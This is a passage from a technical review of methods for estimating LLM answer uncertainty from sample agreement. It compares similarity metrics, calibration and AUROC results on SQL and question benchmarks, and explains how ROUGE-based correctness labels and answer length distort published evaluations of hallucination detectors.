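For multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, checking whether the final answers are identical is usually enough, and Jaccard can do this. Jaccard did better than embeddings in Chen and Mueller's tests, which is consistent with the encoders' trouble with numbers. But that evidence is from 2023, and none of the three 2026 studies included arithmetic.

Metrics seem to separate correct answers from wrong ones less well when they compare the reasoning as well as the answer. Wang and Zhang tested a method that uses an NLI classifier to match the steps in different samples' reasoning. Its average AUROC was 0.698, lower than that of every method in their study that compared only the answers. Two correct solutions can take different steps, and two solutions with nearly identical steps can differ in the final calculation. Word overlap would probably have the same problem,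 since most of the words in a worked solution belong to the reasoning.

On open questions with short answers, NLI has the best record among metrics that need no further training. It beat cosine by about 0.02 in Wang and Zhang's study and ROUGE-L by 0.08 in Agnimo and colleagues' study. These gaps can't be added together or ranked against each other, because the studies used different models, questions and marks. Of the studies described here, only Chen and Mueller's compared Jaccard, embeddings and NLI directly, and it used models that are now several generations old.

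The evidence is weakest for long answers. Non-contradiction was the best metric for these, but its AUROC was 0.65, so it ranked a wrong answer as more certain than a right one about a third of the time. Agnimo and colleagues tested whole responses of several paragraphs, in which one false claim has little effect on any similarity score. Splitting the answers into separate claims and checking how many samples support each one would avoid that problem. Wang and Zhang describe several methods that do this, but their tests used only questions with short answers.

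## Can an average similarity be read as a probability of being correct?

An average similarity usually can't be read as a probability of being correct unless it has been calibrated on examples marked correct or incorrect. The formulas for Jaccard, ROUGE and cosine don't connect the score to how often the model is right, so an average of 0.75 doesn't by itself mean a 75% chance of being correct.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration error does, because it measures the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.20 results in a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Giving every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 results in a perfect AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of about 0.79.

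Lin and colleagues judged their measures only by how well the measures ranked answers. They argued that overconfidence is worth fixing only once a score ranks answers usefully, and that other methods can then calibrate the score. Bhattacharjya and colleagues define confidence as the probability that an answer is correct, so they treat calibration as the main test.

### Six metrics on one SQL benchmark

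In their most detailed comparison, Bhattacharjya and colleagues use BIRD, a benchmark of questions that a model must turn into SQL queries. Its databases come from more than 37 professional fields, and its development set has 1,533 questions. Codellama 34B, a version of Llama 2 specialized for code, wrote five queries at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, for 30 queries per question. The researchers ran the queries to determine which were correct, so no text metric affected the grading.

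The researchers trained on a random half of the data, tested on the other half, and repeated this five times. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into five groups of equal size. Groups with fixed confidence limits, such as 0.8 to 1, can end up almost empty.

Besides the four text metrics, the researchers tested two that are specific to SQL. Makiyama parses both queries and compares the contents of their clauses. Output type classifies each query as simple, join or nested, and scores a pair 1 if both are of the same type and 0 otherwise. In the table, "average" is the mean similarity between an answer and the other samples, and "forest" is a random forest classifier trained on the same similarities.

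| Metric | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, forest | AUROC, average | AUROC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.226 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.388 | 0.090 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.360 | 0.089 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.557 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Makiyama | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Output type | 0.484 | 0.136 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With plain averaging, Jaccard and ROUGE-L rank the answers almost equally well, but ROUGE-L's calibration error is 0.13 higher. Makiyama and cosine have the same AUROC of 0.69, but cosine's calibration error is five times as large. Someone who read the average cosine as a probability would have been off by 56 percentage points on average.

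### Why Jaccard looks better calibrated

Jaccard has a lower calibration error than ROUGE-1 partly because its formula gives lower scores. When neither text repeats a word, ROUGE-1 scores the same pair up to 0.17 higher. On BIRD, ROUGE-1's calibration error was 0.16 higher than Jaccard's, close to the most that this difference could add. Cosine scores are higher still, because sentence encoders give SQL queries similar embeddings and even unrelated texts rarely score near 0.

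High similarity scores are harmful when accuracy is low, and Codellama's accuracy on BIRD was probably low. Xiao and colleagues tested the same model on Spider, a simpler SQL benchmark, where its accuracy was 0.21. This figure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for a baseline that gave every answer a confidence of 1. That baseline amounts to rejecting answers at random, so the area equals the model's accuracy.

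The next table shows how much the ranking of the metrics depends on accuracy. The typical scores are invented, though plausible for SQL. Each entry is the absolute difference between a metric's typical score and the accuracy, which is the metric's smallest possible calibration error.

| Accuracy | Jaccard, typically 0.40 | ROUGE-1, typically 0.57 | Cosine, typically 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
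| 60% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The first row resembles the BIRD results. At 60% accuracy ROUGE-1 would look best, and at 90% cosine would. Real scores would also change with accuracy, since a model that is right more often tends to agree with itself more. Still, Jaccard may have led on BIRD only because its low scores happened to suit a hard task. The same may be true of Makiyama, which had the lowest error with plain averaging but ranked the answers no better than cosine did.

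In Wang and Zhang's comparison, the better-calibrated measure differed between datasets. On HotpotQA, where their four models answered between a quarter and two thirds of the questions correctly, the average calibration error was 0.36 for cosine and 0.18 for NLI entailment. On CoQA, where the models answered more than four fifths correctly, it was 0.10 for cosine and 0.13 for NLI. NLI had the higher average AUROC on both datasets.

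Wang and Zhang compare sampling methods mainly by AUROC and treat calibration as a secondary reference, because many of these methods don't produce numbers that can serve as probabilities. Someone has to choose a formula that maps the numbers onto the range from 0 to 1, and the calibration error then partly reflects that choice. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 examples per dataset to tune this mapping. If about half of 50 answers are right, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.07, so the mapping can be noticeably off. Wang and Zhang also caution that the lower calibration errors of stronger models may largely reflect higher accuracy.

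In their results, a method called Inverse-Entropy had the lowest average calibration error of eleven sampling methods, at 0.12, but also the lowest AUROC, at 0.76. The method rewrites the question several times and checks whether similar questions get similar answers.

Even with the same model, benchmark and metric, the calibration error of a plain average can change a lot depending on which samples are scored. Bhattacharjya and colleagues also ran a test on BIRD that scored only the samples from the three lower temperatures, the ones a user would be likely to accept. The calibration error of average Jaccard fell from 0.226 to 0.096, probably because those samples were right more often. A random forest got 0.089, so training brought almost no improvement in that test.

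### What training on the similarities adds

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests to an answer, such as whether its similarity to the twelfth sample is above 0.6, and places it in a group of training answers with the same test results. The tree's estimate is the share of right answers in that group, and the forest averages the estimates of all its trees. The output is therefore on the scale of accuracy, whatever scale the metric uses. This explains why the calibration errors of the four text metrics, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.56, fell to between 0.089 and 0.093. The remaining differences between the metrics are smaller than the variation between the five runs.

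Training can also change the order of the answers. Fitting only a rising curve from average similarity to accuracy would have kept that order, and so the AUROC, the same. But the forest receives all 29 similarities between an answer and the other samples, and it can treat them differently. Agreement with a sample drawn at temperature 0.25 may mean something different from agreement with one drawn at 1.5, and averaging removes this distinction. The AUROC for cosine rose from 0.69 to 0.77, so the embeddings held useful information that the average lost. For Jaccard it rose by only 0.02, so training helped mostly by putting its scores on a better scale.

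The random forest may not be necessary. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier that adds up weighted similarities, had calibration errors of 0.097 to 0.114 on the four text metrics and AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77.

Training did not improve how well the SQL-specific metrics ranked answers. Makiyama's AUROC stayed at about 0.70. Output type stayed near chance because two joins can retrieve completely different data, and its score of 0 or 1 gives a classifier no other information. Even so, output type's calibration error after training, 0.136, was lower than that of average Jaccard, which ranks answers far better. Bhattacharjya and colleagues conclude that general text metrics suit SQL, at least for this purpose, although they tested only two SQL-specific metrics with one model.

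Their third method, Bayesian aggregation, starts with the share of training answers that are right and updates it for each similarity score, based on how common such a score is among right and wrong answers. It treats the scores as independent evidence, which they are not. Suppose a score of 0.8 is 1.5 times as common for right answers as for wrong ones. One such score multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5, but 29 of them multiply the odds by about 128,000, even if the samples are nearly identical and the scores mostly repeat the same information. The estimates then cluster near 0 or 1.

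On BIRD, this method still had calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.15 for the text metrics. On Spider with Codellama, its error was 0.30, worse than the 0.24 for plain averaging, although both had an AUROC of 0.68. Bhattacharjya and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption is the likely cause.

The BIRD comparison also includes eccentricity, with AUROCs from 0.27 to 0.43. As in the study by Xiao and colleagues, values this low suggest that the researchers treated an answer's distance from the others as confidence in it. Reversing the ranking gives AUROCs of 0.73 for Jaccard, 0.72 for ROUGE-L and 0.60 for cosine. Treating distance as confidence would also explain why selecting one sample per Spider question by eccentricity gave a correct one 1% of the time, compared with 29% for average similarity, since it would favor outliers. The calibration errors for eccentricity are therefore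 not meaningful either.

### Questions and summaries

Bhattacharjya and colleagues ran their main comparison on nine datasets, using Jaccard and scoring only samples from the three lower temperatures. The table shows one dataset of each kind. SamSum is a set of chat conversations to summarize. The ROUGE-L cutoff for a correct answer was 0.5 for questions and 0.3 for summaries.

| Dataset | Model | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, forest | AUROC, average | AUROC, forest |
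|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.272 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| CoQA (questions) | Granite 3.1 8B | 0.206 | 0.015 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SamSum (summaries) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SamSum (summaries) | Granite 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Spider (SQL) | Codellama 34B | 0.238 | 0.036 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Spider (SQL) | Granite 34B Code | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

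On SamSum with Llama, the plain average similarity was already as well calibrated as the forest, although it ranked the summaries poorly. The good calibration looks like a coincidence. About half of the summaries counted as correct, and two summaries of the same conversation apparently share about half of their words. A stricter cutoff for correctness would lower the accuracy but leave the similarities unchanged, so the two would no longer match.

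A very small calibration error can mislead too. On TriviaQA, the forest's calibration error was 0.003, compared with 0.383 for the plain average. But a baseline that used the model's average token probability as its confidence had an error of 0.914 there. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, at most about 9% of the answers were counted as right. When nearly every answer counts as wrong, a classifier can get an error close to 0 by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to 0.

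One baseline also raises a doubt about the calculation. The researchers asked Llama whether each of its answers was true and used the probability of its reply as the confidence, which gave a calibration error of 1.195 on CoQA. The published formula averages gaps between two numbers from 0 to 1, so its result cannot exceed 1. Either some confidences fell outside that range or the software did not follow the formula.

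In further tests, the trained classifiers were still better calibrated than the plain average when ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L replaced Jaccard on CoQA, SamSum and Spider. The same was true on CoQA when the ROUGE-L cutoff was 0.3 or 0.7. Logistic regression did about as well as the forest. The forest's error depended less on the number of samples than the plain average's did.

### Training and testing on the same kind of data

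All of these results come from classifiers trained and tested on random halves of the same dataset, with the same model and sampling procedure. Bhattacharjya and colleagues leave performance on other kinds of data to future work. Their training sets, which they call small, contain about 766 questions with 30 marked queries each for BIRD, and about 500 prompts for each question or summary dataset. Anyone copying the method needs a similar set of reference answers from their own field.

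A trained classifier's estimates can be wrong in a new field even if right and wrong answers have the same patterns of similarity as before, because the classifier has also learned how often the model was right in the training data. Suppose 20% of the training answers were right, and the model is then used on easier questions where 60% are. The odds of a right answer rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. If the patterns of similarity are unchanged, each answer's true odds of being right should be six times what the classifier estimates. An answer with a stated confidence of 50% would be right about 86% of the time.

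In this example the order of the answers stays correct, so the AUROC would not reveal the problem. A new model version, prompt or temperature can change the accuracy in the same way, and marking some of the new answers is the only way to notice.

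## What happens when ROUGE also decides which answers are correct?

An AUROC depends on which answers are labeled correct, and researchers who test uncertainty estimates need thousands of these labels. Many use ROUGE-L to assign them, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They compare each answer with a reference answer from the dataset and count it as correct if the F1 score reaches a cutoff, often 0.3 or 0.5. This takes almost no compute and is more forgiving than requiring an exact match. For example, "Yuri Gagarin" scores 0.67 against the reference "Gagarin", so it passes at either cutoff.

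*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 evaluations of uncertainty methods published since 2020. Five used ROUGE to decide which answers were correct, five used an LLM judge, and the other four used people or another word-overlap score. There is no standard ROUGE cutoff for a correct answer. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) required a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.5, while *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) accepted anything above 0.1.

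### Why correct answers fail

Most reference answers in the usual question-answering datasets are only one or two words long. Suppose the reference is one word and the answer has n words, including that one. The longest common subsequence is then a single word, so

- recall = 1/1 = 1
- precision = 1/n
- F1 = 2 × (1/n) × 1 / (1/n + 1) = 2/(n + 1)

A correct six-word answer scores 2/7, or 0.29, against a one-word reference and fails even at a cutoff of 0.3. An answer of n words that contains all r words of the reference in order scores 2r/(n + r). The table shows the longest answer that can pass, counting a score equal to the cutoff as a pass.

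| Cutoff | One-word reference | Two-word reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 words | 38 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 11 words |
| 0.5 | 3 words | 6 words |
| 0.7 | 1 word | 3 words |

The wording of the reference matters as much as the cutoff. Here are the ROUGE-L scores of the six bridge answers against a short reference and a long one.

| | Answer | Really | Against "1932" | Against "The bridge was opened in 1932" |
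|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge was opened in 1932 | right | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| B | The bridge was opened in 1923 | wrong | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | The bridge was not opened in 1932 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| D | It first carried traffic in 1932 | right | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| E | 1932 | right | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| F | In 1932 the bridge was opened | right | 0.29 | 0.67 |

At a cutoff of 0.3, only E passes with the short reference, and every answer except E passes with the long one. Three of the six marks are wrong with each reference.

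Using recall instead of F1 would remove the length effect, since every answer containing "1932" would score 1. But C, which denies the date, would also pass, as would an answer listing every year from 1920 to 1940.

Extra correct information can also turn a pass into a fail. In one example published by Wang and colleagues, the question is which genes affect a patient's response to the drug warfarin, and the reference lists twelve. The model's answer, "VKORC1 and CYP2C9", counted as correct. If the software compares the answer with each listed gene separately and keeps the best score, the answer gets 0.50, exactly the cutoff. Naming a third correct gene would make the answer four words long and lower the score to 0.40, so the more complete answer would fail.

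### The same detectors under two sets of marks

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much these errors affect published results. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, more than 11,000 questions from three datasets. For each question they drew ten samples at temperature 1 and one answer at temperature 0.1. They graded the low-temperature answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cutoff of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. Answers that the judge classed as refusals counted as wrong.

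The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, but the models often ignored this. On Natural Questions, Mistral's accuracy was 39.0% according to the judge and 7.8% according to ROUGE, so the ROUGE test rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted, most often because of their length. One rejected answer was a 12-word sentence giving the publication date of *Pride and Prejudice* as 1813, which scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". The test also accepted some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

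The next table shows the AUROC of several detectors on Natural Questions under both sets of marks. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own words low probabilities, and length-normalized entropy averages a similar quantity over the ten samples. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how widely the model's internal vectors spread. The detector in the last row uses only the number of tokens in the answer.

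| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Change | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 | 0.709 | 0.700 | −0.009 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.073 | 0.521 | 0.605 | +0.084 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 | 0.778 | 0.742 | −0.036 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 | 0.816 | 0.686 | −0.130 |
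| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 | 0.825 | 0.632 | −0.193 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 | 0.834 | 0.616 | −0.218 |

The study's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The drop of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower score but 31% of the original score, which is the base most readers would expect. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 means guessing. Measured from 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

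It was also the worst case. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher for Llama with the judge's marks than with ROUGE's. The gap shrank for both models when the prompt included five example questions with short answers. With those examples, Llama's average AUROC for perplexity was 0.783 under ROUGE and 0.784 under the judge, but Mistral's on Natural Questions was still 0.17 lower under the judge. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the examples helped partly by teaching the models to match the format of the references.

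The ranking of the detectors also changed. Excluding answer length, effective rank was the best detector for both models under ROUGE, while semantic entropy ranked fourth for Mistral and third for Llama. With the judge's marks, semantic entropy was best for both, so someone choosing a detector from the ROUGE results would have picked the wrong one.

Janiak and colleagues report no AUROC below 0.5 for any detector, dataset or prompt, which is odd because several detectors were close to guessing. They may have reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round. This would matter for perplexity on Mistral, which tended to be lower for longer answers. If those longer answers failed the ROUGE test, the AUROC of 0.852 could be a reversed score, and a user who treated high perplexity as a warning would have done much worse than guessing.

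Effective rank is an example of how ROUGE marks can steer research. Janiak and colleagues adapted it as a new detector and describe its early promise under ROUGE as misleading. In the same year, Wang and colleagues proposed a related method that also uses effective rank and tested it with ROUGE-L marks. It had the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 comparisons, but its average lead over the next best method was only 0.002 to 0.003 for each model. In the table above, changing the marks moved effective rank by about 0.2. The example answers Wang and colleagues published are mostly a few words long, so the length effect was probably smaller in their study, but even a small effect could erase a lead of 0.003.

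### Answer length as a detector

Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, five of them in three words and five in twelve, and every reference is one word. At a ROUGE cutoff of 0.3, the short answers score 0.5 and pass, while the long ones score 0.15 and fail. A detector that only counts words then has a perfect AUROC, even though all ten answers are correct.

Mistral's results were similar. When ROUGE decided which answers were correct and the prompt had no example answers, answer length had an AUROC of 0.93 on Natural Questions, 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.93 on TriviaQA, higher than any real detector on each dataset. When the judge decided instead, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.67.

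That is still better than guessing, so length seems to be somewhat related to correctness. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer. They suggest that a model adds detail to keep a false statement coherent, or that one error leads to others. Refusals may also contribute, because they count as wrong and usually take a full sentence. With example answers in the prompt, the judge classed 692 of Llama's 3,610 answers on Natural Questions as refusals.

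The abstract says that simple measures of length can rival complex detectors. This is fair for some detectors, but semantic entropy remained ahead on average. With the judge's marks and example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy scored 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, while the best of three length measures scored 0.75 and 0.71.

Answer length may explain much of some detectors' success under ROUGE. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for effective rank and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Performance also fell much more for Eigenscore and effective rank than for semantic entropy when the judge, rather than ROUGE, marked the answers.

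Janiak and colleagues isolated the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information. The table shows the AUROC when ROUGE decides which answers are correct.

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
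| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating a correct answer can lower its ROUGE score enough for it to count as wrong. A correct three-word answer scores 0.5 against a one-word reference, but the same answer written twice has six words and scores 0.29, below the 0.3 threshold. The test therefore shows that repeating answers can make a detector look better, even though repetition adds no information.

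The study does not name the detector. Its starting values for Natural Questions and TriviaQA match those of perplexity in the main results, but on SQuAD it starts at 0.842, while perplexity scored 0.516 in the main results and no other detector scored 0.842. The study also doesn't report how the judge marked the repeated answers. The rise is believable because the formula predicts that ROUGE marks will depend more on length as answers get longer, but the size of the rise may not apply to other detectors.

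### How good are the judge's marks?

These comparisons treat GPT-4o-mini as the better marker. To check this, Janiak and colleagues asked three people to mark 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The annotators, unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, agreed well with one another. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

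The study reports precision, recall and kappa for each automatic marker. Precision is the share of answers marked wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the marker caught. The published figures fit the following counts, in which the annotators judged 70 answers wrong and 130 right.

| Marker | Answers marked wrong | Really wrong | Really right | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
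|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Both markers caught the same number of errors, but the ROUGE test also rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers. The main text wrongly describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many errors. The table and the abstract both show high recall and low precision, which the length effect would also produce.

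The 0.40 is specific to this sample, because the researchers deliberately chose many answers on which the two markers disagreed. The markers can't have disagreed on every answer, despite the description in an appendix, because both caught nearly all the real errors and so must have agreed on most of them. By the counts above, they disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. The sample is also unusual in that the judge accepted 55% of it but less than 40% of all Mistral's answers to these questions. Against the judge's marks on all three datasets, ROUGE's average precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

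This sample is reasonable for studying how ROUGE fails, and the evidence that ROUGE rejects many right answers is strong. But the sample doesn't show how often ROUGE fails on an ordinary dataset. The judge also made mistakes, rejecting 24 right answers and accepting 3 wrong ones.

ROUGE also did fairly well in a comparison with other automatic metrics. Janiak and colleagues measured how well each metric separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three datasets, with and without example answers in the prompt. SummaC is based on an NLI classifier, and UniEval is a model trained to evaluate text.

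| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, examples | Mistral, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| SummaC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| UniEval | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

ROUGE beat BERTScore and BLEU in every column, and UniEval was the only metric to beat it in any. Replacing ROUGE with an embedding-based metric such as BERTScore would therefore not solve the problem, and would probably make the marks worse on these datasets.

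### Choosing the test can choose the winner

Ielanskyi and colleagues studied the same problem with more models and more ways of marking answers. The word-overlap tests disagreed substantially with one another and with LLM judges about which answers were correct. On CoQA and SQuAD, the ranking of the uncertainty methods also depended on how answers were marked, and differed mainly between LLM judges and word-overlap tests.

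Part of the disagreement comes from the software. ROUGE-2 gives zero whenever either text is a single word, so it marks every answer wrong when the reference is one word. The usual implementation of BLEU also gives zero when either text has fewer than four words, and the references for most of the questions are that short.

To find out how much a favourable choice could help, the researchers looked for the test and settings that made each of 14 uncertainty methods look best. The table shows how often some of these methods ranked in the top three with an average of several LLM judges and with the most favourable test.

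| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

Even without cheating, a team would get some of this advantage if it tried ROUGE-L at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, then an LLM judge, and reported the setting in which its new method did best. Readers wouldn't see the settings it left out.

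### Random errors and systematic errors

Wrong marks don't always change which method looks best. Suppose the marking errors are random, so that each mark is wrong with probability p whatever the answer looks like. AUROC compares an answer marked right with an answer marked wrong, and there are three possibilities if the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

- Both marks are correct, with probability (1 − p)². The detector ranks the pair properly with its true AUROC.
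- Both marks are wrong, with probability p². The pair is the wrong way round, so the detector scores 1 minus its true AUROC.
- One mark is wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). The two answers are really both right or both wrong, so the detector can only guess and scores 0.5.

Adding these up gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80 and a random 10% of the marks are wrong, its measured AUROC is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would measure 0.70. Random errors move every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the detectors' order unchanged, provided there are enough questions for the errors to average out.

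Marking errors do more damage when right and wrong answers are not equally common. If only 10% of the answers are right and 10% of the marks are wrong, then out of every 100 answers, 9 of the 10 right ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones are marked right. Half the answers marked right are therefore wrong, and the same detector would score about 0.65 instead of 0.74.

Errors that depend on the answer are more harmful because they can favour one detector over another. In the invented example below, every reference is a single word that appears in the right answers but not in the wrong ones. "Agreement" is the confidence from a measure that compares samples well.

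| Question | Really | Words in answer | Agreement | ROUGE mark at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0.90 | right |
| 2 | right | 2 | 0.80 | right |
| 3 | right | 9 | 0.85 | wrong |
| 4 | right | 12 | 0.75 | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | 10 | 0.30 | wrong |

With the true marks, agreement ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. A detector that rates shorter answers as more likely to be correct has an AUROC of 0.56. With the ROUGE marks, the AUROC of agreement falls to 0.88 and that of the length detector rises to 0.94. Asking more questions of the same kind would not fix this, because the ROUGE test would make the same mistake on each long answer.

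Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if the same bias affects both the uncertainty score and the test of correctness, AUROC shifts consistently in one direction, which can make some methods look better than they are. They consider length the most serious known case, but the argument applies to anything that influences both. They hypothesize that a model's stated confidence and an LLM judge's marks might both depend on vocabulary or writing style, a bias that would be much harder to find than one based on length.

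### The same metric in both places

The risk is greatest when the same metric compares the samples and marks the answers. Suppose a model answers a question about one bridge by saying "1932" three times, and a question about another bridge with three sentences worded like A, D and F. All six answers are right, and each reference is just the year. The average ROUGE-L score between samples is 1 for the first question and 0.44 for the second. When ROUGE-L also compares the answers with the references, it marks "1932" correct and a sentence like A wrong.

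ROUGE-L therefore seems to have predicted the error, with high agreement on the answer marked right and low agreement on the one marked wrong. A perfect measure of meaning would not reproduce the marking mistake. It would give both questions an agreement of 1, so its AUROC on this pair would be 0.5 and it would look worse than ROUGE-L.

Long references cause the opposite mistake with the same result. Samples A, B and C have an average ROUGE-L score of 0.84 with one another. If the reference is the full sentence A, all three are marked correct at a threshold of 0.5, even though B and C are wrong. The words they share raise both their agreement with one another and their scores against the reference.

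Using ROUGE to decide which answers were correct may have favored the overlap metrics over cosine in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, but not on database queries, which were not marked with ROUGE.

Using embeddings both to measure uncertainty and to mark answers can inflate a method's score in the same way. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure uncertainty by the spread of the embeddings of ten sampled answers. On three text datasets, where ROUGE-L decided which answers were correct, their method usually scored slightly below semantic entropy. They also tested it on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test with images, after instructing the models to explain their choice in full sentences. Because ROUGE-L was unsuitable for these long answers, they embedded each answer and every option with CLIP, an encoder for images and text, and took the option with the highest cosine similarity to the answer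 as the model's choice.

The new method then beat semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.51 for one model and 0.56 to 0.52 for the other. But the method also used CLIP to embed the samples, so the same encoder measured their agreement and decided which answers were right. If CLIP embeds a certain kind of answer poorly, it could place the samples far apart and also match them to the wrong option. The prompt made this more likely because it told the models to compare their choice with the incorrect options, so each answer mentioned several of them. The test had only 150 questions, and each AUROC had an uncertainty of about 0.08. The larger gap may still be real, but marking the answers by the option they name would be a fairer test.

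### Does the cutoff matter?

Researchers who use ROUGE to mark answers as correct or wrong sometimes defend the method by changing the cutoff and checking that their conclusions hold. Xiao and colleagues did this on five datasets of questions and summaries, and found that correct answers were still more similar to the other samples than wrong answers were. Bhattacharjya and colleagues tried cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and found the same general trends in calibration error.

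These tests show that the results don't depend on one lucky cutoff, but they do little to detect errors caused by answer length. A correct 12-word answer fails against a one-word reference at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so every version of the test has the same systematic error. The check by Bhattacharjya and colleagues also covered only one dataset, one model and three methods. Neither team repeated these tests with an LLM judge.

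A much lower cutoff, such as the 0.1 that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used on their text datasets, lets most long answers pass, but it also lets wrong ones pass. If the reference is "The Great Gatsby", the answer "The book is Moby Dick" shares only the word "the" and scores 0.25.

The better defence is that the length effect is small when answers are about as long as their references. The results for Llama with example answers support this, because most detectors had similar averages under ROUGE and the judge. Researchers can check this on their own data by reporting the AUROC of answer length beside their method's. If length scores nearly as well or better, the marks or the method may depend on length.

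### Several judges

LLM judges don't use ROUGE's length-dependent formula, but they can mark the same answer differently when the judge model or prompt changes, or when the same judge is sampled again. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04. A 95% range would then be about ±0.08, as large as many differences between methods.

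Their solution is to have several judges mark the answers, calculate the AUROC separately for each judge, and average the results. The judges were Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with two prompts and different temperatures. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. Marking all their experiments took fewer than 40 million tokens and cost around $40.

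The halving is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers estimated it by repeatedly drawing n results at random from the 14 they had and averaging them. The standard deviation of such an average falls with the square root of n, so four draws halve it whatever the judges are like. The standard deviation measures how much the judges differ from one another, so if they all make the same mistake, the average will be stable and wrong. Eleven of the 16 judge configurations were versions of Llama 3, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

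Judges also depend on the reference. With one prompt, they checked whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected answer, which works for questions with a single answer. This failed on COLLIE, a set of tasks that require text meeting constraints a program can check. Two texts can satisfy the constraints and have nothing else in common, so a judge that compares their meanings rejects good answers. Only the largest judges, using a prompt that presented the reference as an example, produced rankings of uncertainty methods that correlated with the program's.

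### Tasks with exact answers

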